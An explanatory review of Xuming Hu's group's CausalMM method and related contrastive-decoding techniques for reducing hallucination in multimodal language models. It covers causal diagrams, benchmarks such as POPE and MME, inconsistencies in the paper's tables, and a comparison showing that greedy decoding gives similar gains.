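# Xuming Hu's group on hallucination in multimodal models: CausalMM and related methods

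## Why multimodal models describe things that are not in the image

Xuming Hu is an assistant professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). His group works on large language models (LLMs) and multimodal models, which here means language models joined to an image encoder so they can answer questions about pictures. Much of that work concerns hallucination, which is output that contradicts the image or mentions something not in it. On his homepage, whose text dates from early 2024, Hu lists hallucination first among his research interests and calls reducing it "a prerequisite for the deployment of LLMs in fields such as healthcare and finance".

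Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) attribute many hallucinations to modality priors, which are expectations stored in a model's weights that can override the picture. Their paper, *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced CausalMM, the group's method for reducing hallucination by comparing a multimodal model's normal output with its output under scrambled attention. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025, with Guanyu Zhou as first author and Hu as corresponding author.

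### From picture to word

*OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps that most multimodal models share. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens. A mapping module converts these into the format that the language model uses for text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The visual tokens usually come before the question, and the language model processes both as one sequence.

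Attention is how a model weights the parts of its input. For each position, the model scores the other positions it can draw on and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Both the image encoder and the language model contain attention layers, so a learned expectation can skew the weights in either one.

The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs again, so its own earlier words become part of its input. Huang and colleagues argue that information from the image fades as the text grows longer, so a caption that has mentioned a road may go on to mention cars that are not there.

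### Visual priors and language priors

Zhou and colleagues classify priors by the part of the model that holds them. A language prior is an expectation in the weights of the language model. A standard example is the colour of bananas, which text nearly always describes as yellow or green. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), Leng, Zhang and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a picture of a black banana. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell and the probability of the conventional colours rose.

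A visual prior is stored in the weights of the image encoder. An encoder trained on thousands of seaside photographs, most of them with boats, may encode a few pale specks on open water as boats. Zhou and colleagues show an error of this sort, in which a model describing a volcanic island adds small boats scattered across the ocean.

The boats also show how hard it is to tell the two priors apart from a model's output. Oceans and boats appear together in captions as well as in photographs, so the language model could have supplied the boats by itself. Zhou and colleagues attribute the error to the two objects often occurring together, but don't identify which part of the model was responsible. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes over-reliance on the priors of a single modality from false correlations between modalities, and boats on an ocean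 would fit the second category at least as well.

Priors help a model interpret unclear images. Most bananas are yellow, for example, so a model can reasonably guess that a banana in a blurred photograph is yellow. Priors become a problem when the model follows them even though the image clearly shows something else.

### Whether newer models still lean on priors

Multimodal models often report what they expect to see instead of what is in the image, at least on pictures chosen to defy expectation. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar subjects by one element, such as giving a dog a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked five leading models of early 2025 to count. The models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones, where 75.70% of all answers matched the familiar number. Poor counting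 alone would have scattered the wrong answers instead of concentrating them on that number.

Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful figures for later models in *Seeing is Believing*. Their benchmark has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are rare but possible. They asked each model every question first without the picture, to find its default answer, and then with it. Among the questions that a model got wrong without the picture, they counted how often it gave the same answer with the picture. GPT-5.5 did so on 26.0% of these questions, Gemini 3 Flash (preview) on 28.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30.4%. The open models ranged from 30.0% to 72.1%. These are not error rates for everyday photographs, because the picture in every question conflicts with common sense.

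In Ma and colleagues' totals, the rate drops from 51.5% at 2 billion parameters to 30.0% at 38 billion in the InternVL3.5 family, and from 63.2% at 3 billion to 37.0% at 72 billion in Qwen2.5-VL. They conclude that greater size does not cure the problem, but their results support the narrower claim that the largest models still have a substantial rate and that the bigger model does no better in some categories of question. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate from 42.7% to 47.7% on Qwen3-VL-8B, the only model for which they report it.

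Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also examined the effect of reasoning in *Perception Without Engagement*, which tested 17 models on cause and effect in video. Each model received a clip and a list of events, and had to pick the events that caused the last one. On average, the models found 33.9% of the true causes. When the researchers added invented causes that a language model rated as more probable than the real ones, the average fell to 3.8%. (The paper's text gives 2.4%, but its table and its stated drop of 88.7% both yield 3.8%.) When blank frames replaced the video, 15 of the 17 models found more of the true causes. Yet most of the models could describe the clips well when asked, so they could recognise what the video showed but failed to use it.

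Liang and colleagues also report that models rely more on text after stronger post-training, the later stage of training that here teaches them to reason at length. Four of their models allow a direct comparison. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that stayed the same after a change to the video, so lower is better.

| Model | Blank video: standard → reasoning version | Generated clips: standard → reasoning version |
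|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.4% → 75.2% | 40.6% → 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 52.5% → 79.3% | 54.1% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 62.1% → 65.0% | 68.6% → 63.8% |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 47.4% → 56.1% | 63.2% → 52.4% |

All four models get worse with blank video, but with generated clips two get worse and two improve. The blank condition is the cleaner test because the generated clips still show the events named in the list, though in a scene that does not match the rest of the video, so a model that keeps its answer is less clearly wrong. The claim holds up, but for two of the four models the effect is small or depends on the condition.

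How much priors matter in a test depends heavily on the questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about images that were never attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. On six widely used benchmarks, four such models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without visual input. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with their own benchmark, on which six smaller open models fell to between 1% and 9% without the image. This result shows that it is possible to write questions that common sense cannot answer, but the same models may still rely on their expectations when an image is present.

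### Choosing the next token

Training can weaken a prior, but CausalMM and its closest competing methods are training-free. They keep a trained model's weights fixed and change how it produces text at the step where logits become a word.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while direct sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. If a model gives the right answer to a yes/no question a 70% probability, it answers correctly every time under greedy decoding but only 70% of the time under direct sampling.

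Contrastive decoding adds a comparison before the choice. It sets the model's normal logits against logits from a deliberately worsened run or from an earlier layer, and favours tokens that do better in the normal run. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), the method of Leng and colleagues' 2023 paper, worsens the run by covering the image with random noise. The banana experiment supplies the reasoning: if noise strengthens the prior, then whatever the noised run favours is suspect. For each token VCD computes

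contrasted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the real image − α × logit with the noised image

and applies softmax to the result. The number α sets the strength of the correction; at α = 0 nothing changes, and Leng and colleagues normally use 1.

The subtraction has an obvious weakness. A noised run still follows grammar and common sense, so VCD penalises good tokens along with bad ones, and it can lift an absurd token merely because the noised run found it more absurd still. Leng and colleagues therefore add a plausibility constraint. It removes every token whose probability in the normal run is below β times that of the run's favourite, with β normally at 0.1. Some invented logits for the black banana show both steps, with α = 1:

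| Token | Real image | Noised image | Contrasted | Probability relative to favourite (real image) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.00 | kept |
| black | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.82 | kept |
| piano | −2.0 | −10.0 | 6.0 | 0.006 | removed |

Without any correction, greedy decoding produces "yellow", and direct sampling produces "black" about 45% of the time. The contrast alone would make "piano" the most likely answer. With the constraint added, "piano" is excluded and "black" has a probability of about 83%.

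The constraint also has an effect separate from the contrast. Leng and colleagues note that when the normal run is confident, often only one token passes the cut-off. Direct sampling must then pick that token, which gives the same answer as greedy decoding.

OPERA, a method by Huang and colleagues, uses beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once. It lowers the scores of candidates in which attention concentrates on a few earlier tokens, such as a full stop, because this pattern often comes shortly before a hallucination. If the pattern persists, OPERA goes back to the token where attention concentrated and chooses a different continuation.

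### What the tests measure

POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, asks yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, designed it because tests based on captions reacted too strongly to the wording of the instruction and favoured short captions. Half the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects come from one of three settings:

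- **Random:** any object that is not in the picture.
- **Popular:** absent objects that are common in the dataset as a whole.
- **Adversarial:** absent objects that often accompany what is in the picture, such as a boat for an ocean.

The adversarial setting targets priors most directly. The version that Leng and colleagues used for VCD draws 500 images from each of three datasets and asks six questions per image in each setting, for 27,000 questions in all. Researchers report accuracy, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct), recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes") and F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that answers "yes" to everything has perfect recall and 50% accuracy, so a method can change these figures just by making a model more or less likely to answer "yes".

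CHAIR evaluates free-form descriptions by comparing the objects a caption mentions with those known to be in the image. It measures the share of mentioned objects that are invented and the share of captions with at least one invented object. Lower scores are better on both measures. CHAIR is closer than POPE to how people use these models, but short captions have fewer chances to include an error. *H-POPE* (2024), an extension of POPE, also criticizes CHAIR for depending on the instruction and the length of the caption.

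MME is a benchmark with ten subtasks on perception and four on cognition. Studies of hallucination mostly use four of the perception subtasks, which test the existence, number, position and colour of objects. Each image has two questions. A subtask is scored out of 200 by adding the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so a gain in MME points is not a gain in percentage points.

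VLind-Bench tests for language priors with generated images that contradict common sense. A model's answer from the image alone counts towards the language-prior score only if the model has first shown that it has the relevant everyday knowledge, can recognise the objects, and will accept an odd situation when a text describes it. This keeps ignorance or poor recognition from being mistaken for a language prior. Vo and colleagues object that the benchmark's yes/no questions often contain the misleading statement, so it is unclear whether the picture or the wording caused a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues add that the benchmark assumes that every model has the same expectations, whereas the models they compared agreed on less than 80% of items.

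## How CausalMM works

CausalMM is a form of contrastive decoding that replaces the model's attention weights instead of altering the picture as VCD does. Zhou and colleagues justify this with a structural causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which.

### The causal diagram

The diagram has eight variables and eleven arrows:

| Variable | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|
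| Image | none |
| Text tokens | none |
| Visual prior | none |
| Language prior | none |
| Visual attention (in the image encoder) | image, visual prior |
| Visual tokens | image, visual attention, visual prior |
| Language-model attention | text tokens, language prior |
| Output | visual tokens, text tokens, language-model attention, language prior |

Visual attention reaches the output only through the visual tokens, while language-model attention has an arrow straight to the output.

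Both priors are confounders, meaning common causes of attention and output. Suppose an encoder's attention falls on pale specks in the sea and the model then writes "boats". The attention may have caused the word, or a prior favoring boats may have caused both. We can't tell which just from seeing them occur together.

CausalMM's causal graph has no arrow from the visual tokens to the language model's attention, although a language model computes that attention from visual and text tokens together. Zhou and colleagues describe their intervention on this attention as removing the influence of the visual tokens, which implies that the arrow should be there. If it were added, the visual tokens would be another confounder, and the equation for the language effect would have to hold them constant. The omission does little harm in practice, because the run with scrambled language attention uses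 the same picture and an unaltered encoder, which keeps the visual tokens constant.

### Intervention and the back-door formula

An intervention sets a variable by hand instead of letting its usual causes determine it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation for this, do(a). *MMEmb-R1* (2026) defines the operation as fixing the variable and cutting the arrows that lead into it in the causal graph. Setting the attention by hand stops the priors from influencing it, so any remaining link between attention and output must be the effect of attention on output.

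Often nobody can intervene, and researchers have only observations. The back-door formula recovers the effect of an intervention from such data:

P(o | do(a)) = Σₘ P(o | a, m) P(m)

Here o is an output, a is a state of the attention and m is a state of the modality priors. P(o | do(a)) is the probability of the output if someone sets the attention to a. P(o | a, m) is the probability of the output among cases with attention a and priors m. P(m) is the overall probability of those priors, and Σₘ adds up the product of these last two terms for every possible m.

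Zhou and colleagues derive the formula in an appendix. They first split the probability on the left by the state of the priors. Setting the attention by hand doesn't change the priors, so each state keeps its ordinary frequency P(m). Among cases with the same priors, no confounding remains, so observing an attention state gives the same probability as setting it by hand.

The formula corrects for the influence of the prior, as an example with invented numbers shows. Half of a large collection of models have a strong prior for boats and half have a weak one. When attention falls on the specks, the first group writes "boat" 90% of the time and the second 50%. Forcing every model's attention onto the specks would produce "boat" in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of cases. But if attention falls there unprompted in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, the first group makes up 80% of the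 cases where it does, and the prior raises the observed rate by 12 points to 82%.

### Scrambling the attention

CausalMM intervenes by replacing attention weights with artificial ones, which Zhou and colleagues call counterfactual attention. They take four kinds from earlier work on image classification. The table applies each kind to invented weights for an image with four patches, ignoring the small constants in the equations.

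| Attention | How CausalMM obtains the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | the model computes them | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Random | draw a number between 0 and 1 for each position, then scale | 0.31, 0.12, 0.38, 0.19 |
| Uniform | give every position the average weight | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Reversed | subtract each weight from the largest one | 0.00, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Shuffled | move the existing weights to other positions | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 |

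The reversed weights add up to 1.4 instead of 1, and their equation doesn't rescale them. Random attention worked best in the group's tests.

Zhou and colleagues use shuffling only in the image encoder, arguing that token order matters in language. This argument is not very convincing, since random weights discard token order just as much.

The method has three variants. The vision-only variant scrambles attention in the image encoder, so the language model receives distorted visual tokens. The language-only variant keeps the visual tokens intact and scrambles attention inside the language model. The combined variant, which the paper calls multimodal collaboration, scrambles attention in both.

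### Choosing a word

Write l for a token's normal logit, l_vision for its logit when the encoder's attention is scrambled and l_language for its logit when the language model's attention is scrambled. The combined rule is

new logit = l + γ[(l − l_vision) + (l − l_language)]

followed by a plausibility cut-off like the one in VCD. Each bracketed difference measures how much the token gains from normal attention. Tokens that gain a lot move up, and tokens that do equally well under scrambled attention stay where they are. The number γ sets the strength of the correction. The single variants use only one of the two differences.

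Suppose someone asks whether there is a chair in a picture that has none. With invented logits and γ = 1, the rule gives:

| Token | Normal | Vision scrambled | Language scrambled | New, vision-only | New, language-only | New, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| No | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

For "Yes", the combined score is 2.0 + (2.0 − 2.1) + (2.0 − 1.9) = 2.0. For "No", it is 1.8 + (1.8 − 0.9) + (1.8 − 1.5) = 3.0, so the answer flips from "Yes" to "No". The score for "Yes" barely changes when the attention changes, which suggests that it comes from an expectation, while the score for "No" depends heavily on where the encoder's attention falls. The vision-only variant also flips the answer, but the language-only variant produces a tie.

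Rearranging the vision-only rule gives (1 + γ) × l − γ × l_vision, which is VCD's formula with a different worsened run. The combined rule uses both kinds of contrast and gives the normal logit a weight of 1 + 2γ, so at the same γ it applies a stronger contrast than either single variant.

The equations in the paper differ from this description in several ways. The printed cut-off takes the larger of a token's score and minus infinity, which is always the score, so it removes no tokens. The formula also subtracts a threshold term and the highest normal logit from every token's score, but this leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged because the amount is the same for every token. VCD's plausibility constraint uses these same terms, so Zhou and colleagues presumably meant to apply it. In the example, "No" would pass a cut-off of 0.1, because it is 82% as likely as "Yes" in the normal run.

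The formula also selects the highest-scoring token, which is greedy decoding, but Zhou and colleagues state in the conference version that all their experiments use direct sampling. With direct sampling, the model in the example would answer "No" only 73% of the time. Neither the method section nor the description of the experimental set-up gives a value for γ or the cut-off, so anyone reproducing the results has to take both from the released code.

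For the combined variant, the paper defines the causal effect by scrambling both kinds of attention in the same run, but the decoding rule adds the effects of scrambling each kind in a separate run. The two results match only if scrambling one kind doesn't change the effect of scrambling the other, which is unlikely when one part of the model feeds the next.

As written, CausalMM's combined variant needs two extra runs per token, and the single variants need one. In *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), normal decoding on LLaVA-1.5 took 29.65 milliseconds per token, while VCD, which adds one run, took 56.04. *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) describes a different method that uses three runs, which triples the decoding time when they happen one after another. Processing them as a batch made the method about 2.27 times faster but used more memory. The combined variant of CausalMM should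 behave similarly.

### Whether the causal argument holds

Part of the causal interpretation is sound, because Zhou and colleagues test the effect of attention by experiment rather than infer it from correlations. They change the attention, keep the picture, question and weights fixed, and measure how the logits change. The difference is a causal effect of changing the attention. In *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, Rašajski et al. (2026) use the same difference between outputs under normal and random attention, which they call the total direct effect. They train a model to make correct predictions from this difference, so that its attention settles on the relevant parts of a face.

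CausalMM's decoding rule, however, doesn't use the back-door formula. It contains no sum over priors, and adding one wouldn't help, because a trained model has one set of weights and therefore one state of the priors. P(m) is 1 for that state and 0 for all others, so the sum reduces to P(o | a, m). In the boat example, a model with the strong prior would still write "boat" 90% of the time, not 70%, when its attention falls on the specks.

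CausalMM also doesn't need the adjustment formula, because it intervenes directly. The formula estimates the result of an intervention from observations when nobody can intervene. Observations alone couldn't provide the data it needs anyway, since a given model always computes the same attention for a given picture and question and never produces the scrambled version by itself.

*Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025) makes more use of the formula, in a method for judging sentiment from several kinds of input. The confounders in this case are misleading features of the data, which vary from one example to the next. The full adjustment is hard to carry out, so the method approximates it.

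A more serious difficulty follows from the subtraction itself. Scrambling attention removes everything that attention contributed, including whatever the priors had already put into it. CausalMM then amplifies the difference, so it strengthens the good and the bad contributions alike. Take the pale specks again, with invented logits and the vision-only rule at γ = 1. The specks are foam, but the encoder's expectation of boats draws its attention to them:

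| Token | Normal | Vision scrambled | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| foam | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "boat" rises from 52% to 71%. The rule raises the probability of this hallucination because it treats dependence on attention as a sign that a word is well supported.

The subtraction can weaken a prior that reaches the output without going through attention, such as by the direct arrow from the language prior in the diagram, but it amplifies a prior that works through attention. Yet Zhou and colleagues introduce modality priors as biases that damage the output through attention, which is the kind their rule handles worst. Whether CausalMM helps on balance depends on which route causes more of the error, and the equations don't determine which one does.

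It is also unclear how far the scrambled run isolates the priors. A model never encounters random attention in training, so a token's logit may drop simply because the scrambling disrupts the model's processing. Rašajski and colleagues note that randomly drawn weights can range from poor to informative, so a single draw may resemble sensible attention. CausalMM's definition of the causal effect allows for this by averaging over many counterfactual attention maps, but its decoding rule uses only one set of counterfactual logits for each kind of attention.

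### Owl: attention as a mediator

*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a different causal diagram. Its method, Owl, leaves the image encoder alone and divides the language model's attention into attention to visual tokens and attention to text tokens. Both are mediators, variables that carry a cause's effect to the output. The priors affect the output only through them.

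This makes the direct arrow from the language prior to the output a point of disagreement. If Yu and colleagues are right that no such arrow exists, scrambling all the attention removes the priors' entire influence, and CausalMM's subtraction amplifies all of it. But their assumption seems too strong, because language models also have layers that process each position separately, without attention, and the weights of those layers store learned associations too.

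Owl adjusts attention instead of scrambling it. For each layer, it divides the average attention weight on visual tokens by the average weight on text tokens. Yu and colleagues found that this ratio tends to be lower when the model produces a hallucinated token. They measured its distribution on 2,000 hallucinated samples and set a threshold for each layer. Owl is supposed to intervene more strongly when the ratio falls below the threshold, but the printed formula has the wrong sign and would weaken the intervention.

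Owl then runs the model in two versions. The first strengthens attention to the image and weakens attention to the text, and the second does the opposite. On LLaVA-1.5, the basic setting for the first version raises visual attention by 40% and halves textual attention. Owl favours tokens that score higher in the first version than in the second. The second version deliberately imitates the suspected fault, which random attention does not do.

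Yu and colleagues say that CausalMM "inherently amplifies hallucinatory signals", which resembles the difficulty with the subtraction. This can't be its main effect, because in their own results for LLaVA-1.5, CausalMM reduced the share of captions containing an invented object from 47.4% under greedy decoding to 35.8%. Owl reduced it to 26.2%. Part of CausalMM's improvement may come from shorter captions, since their average length fell from 108.7 to 87.6, compared with 98.4 for Owl. Yu and colleagues report the best of 20 runs, so their comparison is only a rough guide.

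### Single attention heads

Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute separate sets of weights. CausalMM scrambles all the heads in a layer at once. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined heads one at a time in five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They paired each false-premise question, such as one that presupposes an object missing from the picture, with a neutral question about the same picture. They then used path patching, which inserts one head's output from the neutral run into the misleading run, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the false answer over the true one, averaged over 256 examples. A drop in this preference means the head's original output was driving the hallucination, while a rise means it was suppressing it.

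All five models had both driving and resisting heads. The driving heads had about 1.5 times as much total influence as the resisting heads and were spread widely, whereas the five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of all resistance. Jiang and colleagues checked these roles by switching off groups of heads while the models answered 500 new questions. Switching off the driving heads reduced hallucination in every model, and switching off the resisting heads increased it. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made little difference.

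On the full test set, removing the driving heads lowered LLaVA-NeXT's hallucination rate from 44.4% to 22.4%, but Qwen2.5-VL's rate fell only from 28.8% to 22.5%. Jiang and colleagues also built MACI, which switches off the driving heads only when a detector finds a conflict between the question and the picture. MACI reduced hallucination in all five models, but LLaVA's accuracy on the neutral questions dropped from 63.4% to 56.9%.

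These results make the effect of scrambling whole layers harder to interpret. When Jiang and colleagues removed equal numbers of heads that drive hallucination and heads that resist it, the two effects partly cancelled, and hallucination often came close to its original rate or exceeded it. A difference in logits after scrambling whole layers would mix the two effects in the same way. This evidence is indirect, because they did not test CausalMM and they studied false statements in questions, which differ from expectations stored in the weights.

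It is also unclear whether a head keeps its role from one task to another. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the link between attention to the image and hallucination changes direction between a set of POPE questions and a set of COCO images. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that patching single heads had no notable effect in LLaVA and Qwen models. In InternVL3, patching one head changed 13 of 50 answers, and that head placed 96% of its attention on its own position and almost none on the image. However, that study counted changed answers, while Jiang and colleagues measured shifts in probability and then removed dozens of heads together. The first method could therefore have missed many small effects that added up in the second.

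## CausalMM's results and what explains them

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE is about five percentage points higher with CausalMM than with direct sampling. Greedy decoding alone gives the model nearly the same scores as CausalMM, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from scrambling the attention.

Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiments on two open multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. An appendix adds POPE results for InstructBLIP, which has a different kind of mapping module, and for Chameleon, which processes image and text tokens in one network. The baseline is always direct sampling, and no table includes greedy decoding.

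### Scores on POPE

The table shows accuracy on POPE for LLaVA-1.5, averaged over three datasets of photographs (MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA).

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 83.72 | 79.73 | 76.02 |
| DoLa | 84.78 | 79.75 | 76.32 |
| VCD | 86.05 | 81.52 | 77.84 |
| OPERA | 88.64 | 83.34 | 76.68 |
| AGLA | 88.54 | 85.14 | 81.13 |
| CausalMM, vision-only | 87.17 | 83.13 | 78.62 |
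| CausalMM, language-only | 86.84 | 84.31 | 78.59 |
| CausalMM, combined | 88.79 | 85.06 | 80.36 |

DoLa contrasts the model's final logits with those from an earlier layer. AGLA adds logits from a second copy of the image in which regions unrelated to the question are masked. AGLA scores slightly higher than CausalMM in the popular setting and 0.8 points higher in the adversarial setting, which targets priors most directly. Zhou and colleagues write that their combined variant achieves the highest accuracy, but AGLA appears only in the appendix.

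OPERA almost ties with CausalMM in the random setting but falls well behind in the adversarial one. OPERA's precision and recall imply that it answers "yes" to about 63% of the adversarial questions, though "yes" is the correct answer to only 50% of them.

CausalMM's lead over VCD may be smaller than it appears in the table. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) reports 87.73% (random) and 85.38% (popular) for VCD with LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO, while Zhou and colleagues report 86.40% and 83.53%. The direct-sampling scores in the two papers are within a point of each other. Against the higher VCD scores, CausalMM would lead by 1.2 and 1.8 points instead of 2.5 and 3.6.

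The gains on InstructBLIP are larger. The combined variant raises average accuracy from 80.42% to 87.87% in the random setting, from 76.09% to 82.00% in the popular setting, and from 72.37% to 78.08% in the adversarial setting. It beats AGLA in all three. On Chameleon, the paper reports only the language-only variant, which raises accuracy from about 59% to 65% over all settings. Chameleon's baseline is close to the 50% expected from guessing because it answers "yes" to most questions.

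### The headline figures and free-form answers

The abstract gives a maximum improvement of 65.3% on VLind-Bench, the test for language priors. The introduction gives the same gain as 143.7 points, summed over six indicators. These figures imply that the total rose from about 220 to about 364 out of a possible 600, an average gain of roughly 24 points per indicator. This is a large gain, but the indicators also cover everyday knowledge and object recognition, so the sum doesn't measure reliance on priors alone.

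The other headline figure is a gain of 164 points on MME, whose 14 subtasks add up to 2,800 points. Some of the gain has little to do with invented objects. On Qwen2-VL, the combined variant raised scores for reading text from 147.50 to 170.00 and for recognising celebrities from 147.64 to 168.23, while counting rose only from 160 to 165.

When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate answers to open-ended questions, the overall rating barely changed, from 84.7 with direct sampling to 85.0 with the combined variant. The rating for conversation rose by 1.1 points, detail stayed the same, and complex questions fell by 0.4. Differences this small could easily be noise. The rating also covers more than hallucination, so a modest reduction in invented objects might not show up in it.

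The paper's examples are mixed. In the description of the volcanic island, CausalMM removed the invented boats and mentioned a city that the original answer had missed. It failed on a photograph of an open fridge containing yoghurt and strawberries, but no strawberry yoghurt. Asked whether there was any strawberry-flavoured yoghurt, the model said yes with and without CausalMM. Yoghurt and strawberries are both in the picture, so a model could make this mistake even while attending to the right places. Zhou and colleagues attribute the method's limits to the image encoder and the language model, which CausalMM leaves unchanged.

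### Which attention and which layers

Zhou and colleagues compared the four kinds of counterfactual attention and found that random attention improved the scores most. They think this is because random attention is close to average attention, which they consider a more representative baseline. But uniform attention gives every position exactly the average weight, so if that were the reason, it should have done at least as well.

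They also varied where in the language model they scrambled the attention. Scrambling between the shallow and middle layers worked best, and they suggest that language priors have most of their influence there. Another possibility is that a disturbance in an early layer passes through more layers and so produces a bigger contrast.

Neither experiment tests the plausibility constraint without the scrambled attention, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

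### Errors in the tables

Several entries in the conference version are inconsistent:

- OPERA's F1 on A-OKVQA is 84.59 in all three settings. Its precision and recall imply about 88.6 for random and 77.7 for adversarial, so only the popular figure is right.
- The language-only variant has a precision of 91.80 in the popular setting on MSCOCO. The accuracy, recall and F1 in the same row imply about 86.2.
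- The language-only rows for random and popular on A-OKVQA are identical in every figure, although the questions about absent objects differ. Direct sampling, VCD and the vision-only variant all lose about four points between these settings, so the popular row is probably a copy.
- Chameleon's baseline row for random questions on GQA repeats the one for A-OKVQA.

Because of the first error, the paper gives OPERA's three-dataset average F1 in the random setting as 87.43 instead of about 88.8. The corrected average is higher than the 88.26 of CausalMM's combined variant. The adversarial average already uses the right value.

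CausalMM's recall is harder to explain because it varies widely across the three settings. On MSCOCO, the combined variant's recall is 82.00, 88.20 and 78.40. The questions about present objects seem to be the same in each setting, since OPERA's recall barely changes (85.26, 85.26 and 85.20). With 1,500 such questions per setting, chance can't account for a gap of almost ten points, but using different values of γ or the cut-off in each setting could. If the researchers tuned these separately, the scores overstate what a user would get with one fixed configuration.

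### Comparison with greedy decoding

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) pose the main challenge to this family of methods. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, they argue that contrastive decoding improves POPE scores without reducing hallucination. They tested VCD, Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on Qwen-VL. ICD worsens the second run with a misleading instruction, while SID worsens it by keeping only the image tokens that receive little attention. They did not test or cite CausalMM.

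They give two reasons for the gains. One is that the contrast makes models answer "yes" more often. With a noised image, LLaVA-1.5 mostly answers "no" because the noise hides the object, and subtracting that run's output pushes the final answer towards "yes". This helps when the model answers "yes" too rarely. Under greedy decoding on random MSCOCO questions, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial GQA questions, where the share was already 54.0%, VCD raised it to 63.3% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

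Yin and colleagues then produced similar gains with methods unrelated to hallucination. One asks the model to answer "yes" if possible. Another changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close, and it beat VCD in all three settings on MSCOCO with the smaller LLaVA-1.5.

The other reason is the plausibility constraint, which often leaves direct sampling with only one token to choose from. Applying the constraint without any contrast raised the smaller model's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points across the datasets. Yin and colleagues overstate this effect when they say it accounts for nearly all of the gain. On random MSCOCO questions, the constraint added 1.8 points to direct sampling, while VCD added 4.2. The shift towards "yes" could explain the remainder.

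Their greedy scores allow a comparison with CausalMM. The table again averages LLaVA-1.5's accuracy over the three datasets.

| Setting | Sampling (Zhou and colleagues) | CausalMM, combined | Sampling (Yin and colleagues) | Greedy (Yin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.7 | 88.8 | 84.0 | 88.4 |
| Popular | 79.7 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| Adversarial | 76.0 | 80.4 | 76.7 | 81.1 |

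The sampling scores from the two papers differ by at most 0.7 points, so the comparison is reasonable even though the experiments were separate. Greedy decoding matches CausalMM in the popular setting, trails it by 0.4 points in the random setting and leads it by 0.7 in the adversarial setting. It also runs the model only once per token, compared with three times for the combined variant. An earlier paper, *Pensieve* (2024), reports almost the same greedy averages for the random and popular settings (88.4 and 85.1).

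Similarly, on MME, switching LLaVA-1.5 from direct sampling to greedy decoding added 256 points in Yin and colleagues' tests, more than CausalMM's best gain of 164.

CausalMM's results differ between datasets, which the averages don't show. It beats greedy decoding on MSCOCO by up to 1.8 points but trails it on GQA by 0.9 to 1.6. A push towards "yes" would produce roughly this pattern, because LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too rarely on MSCOCO and is closer to balanced on GQA. CausalMM's precision and recall show that it answers "yes" more often than direct sampling in eight of the nine tests, usually by one to three points. This explanation fits CausalMM less well than VCD, whose shift in the same model is mostly seven or eight points.

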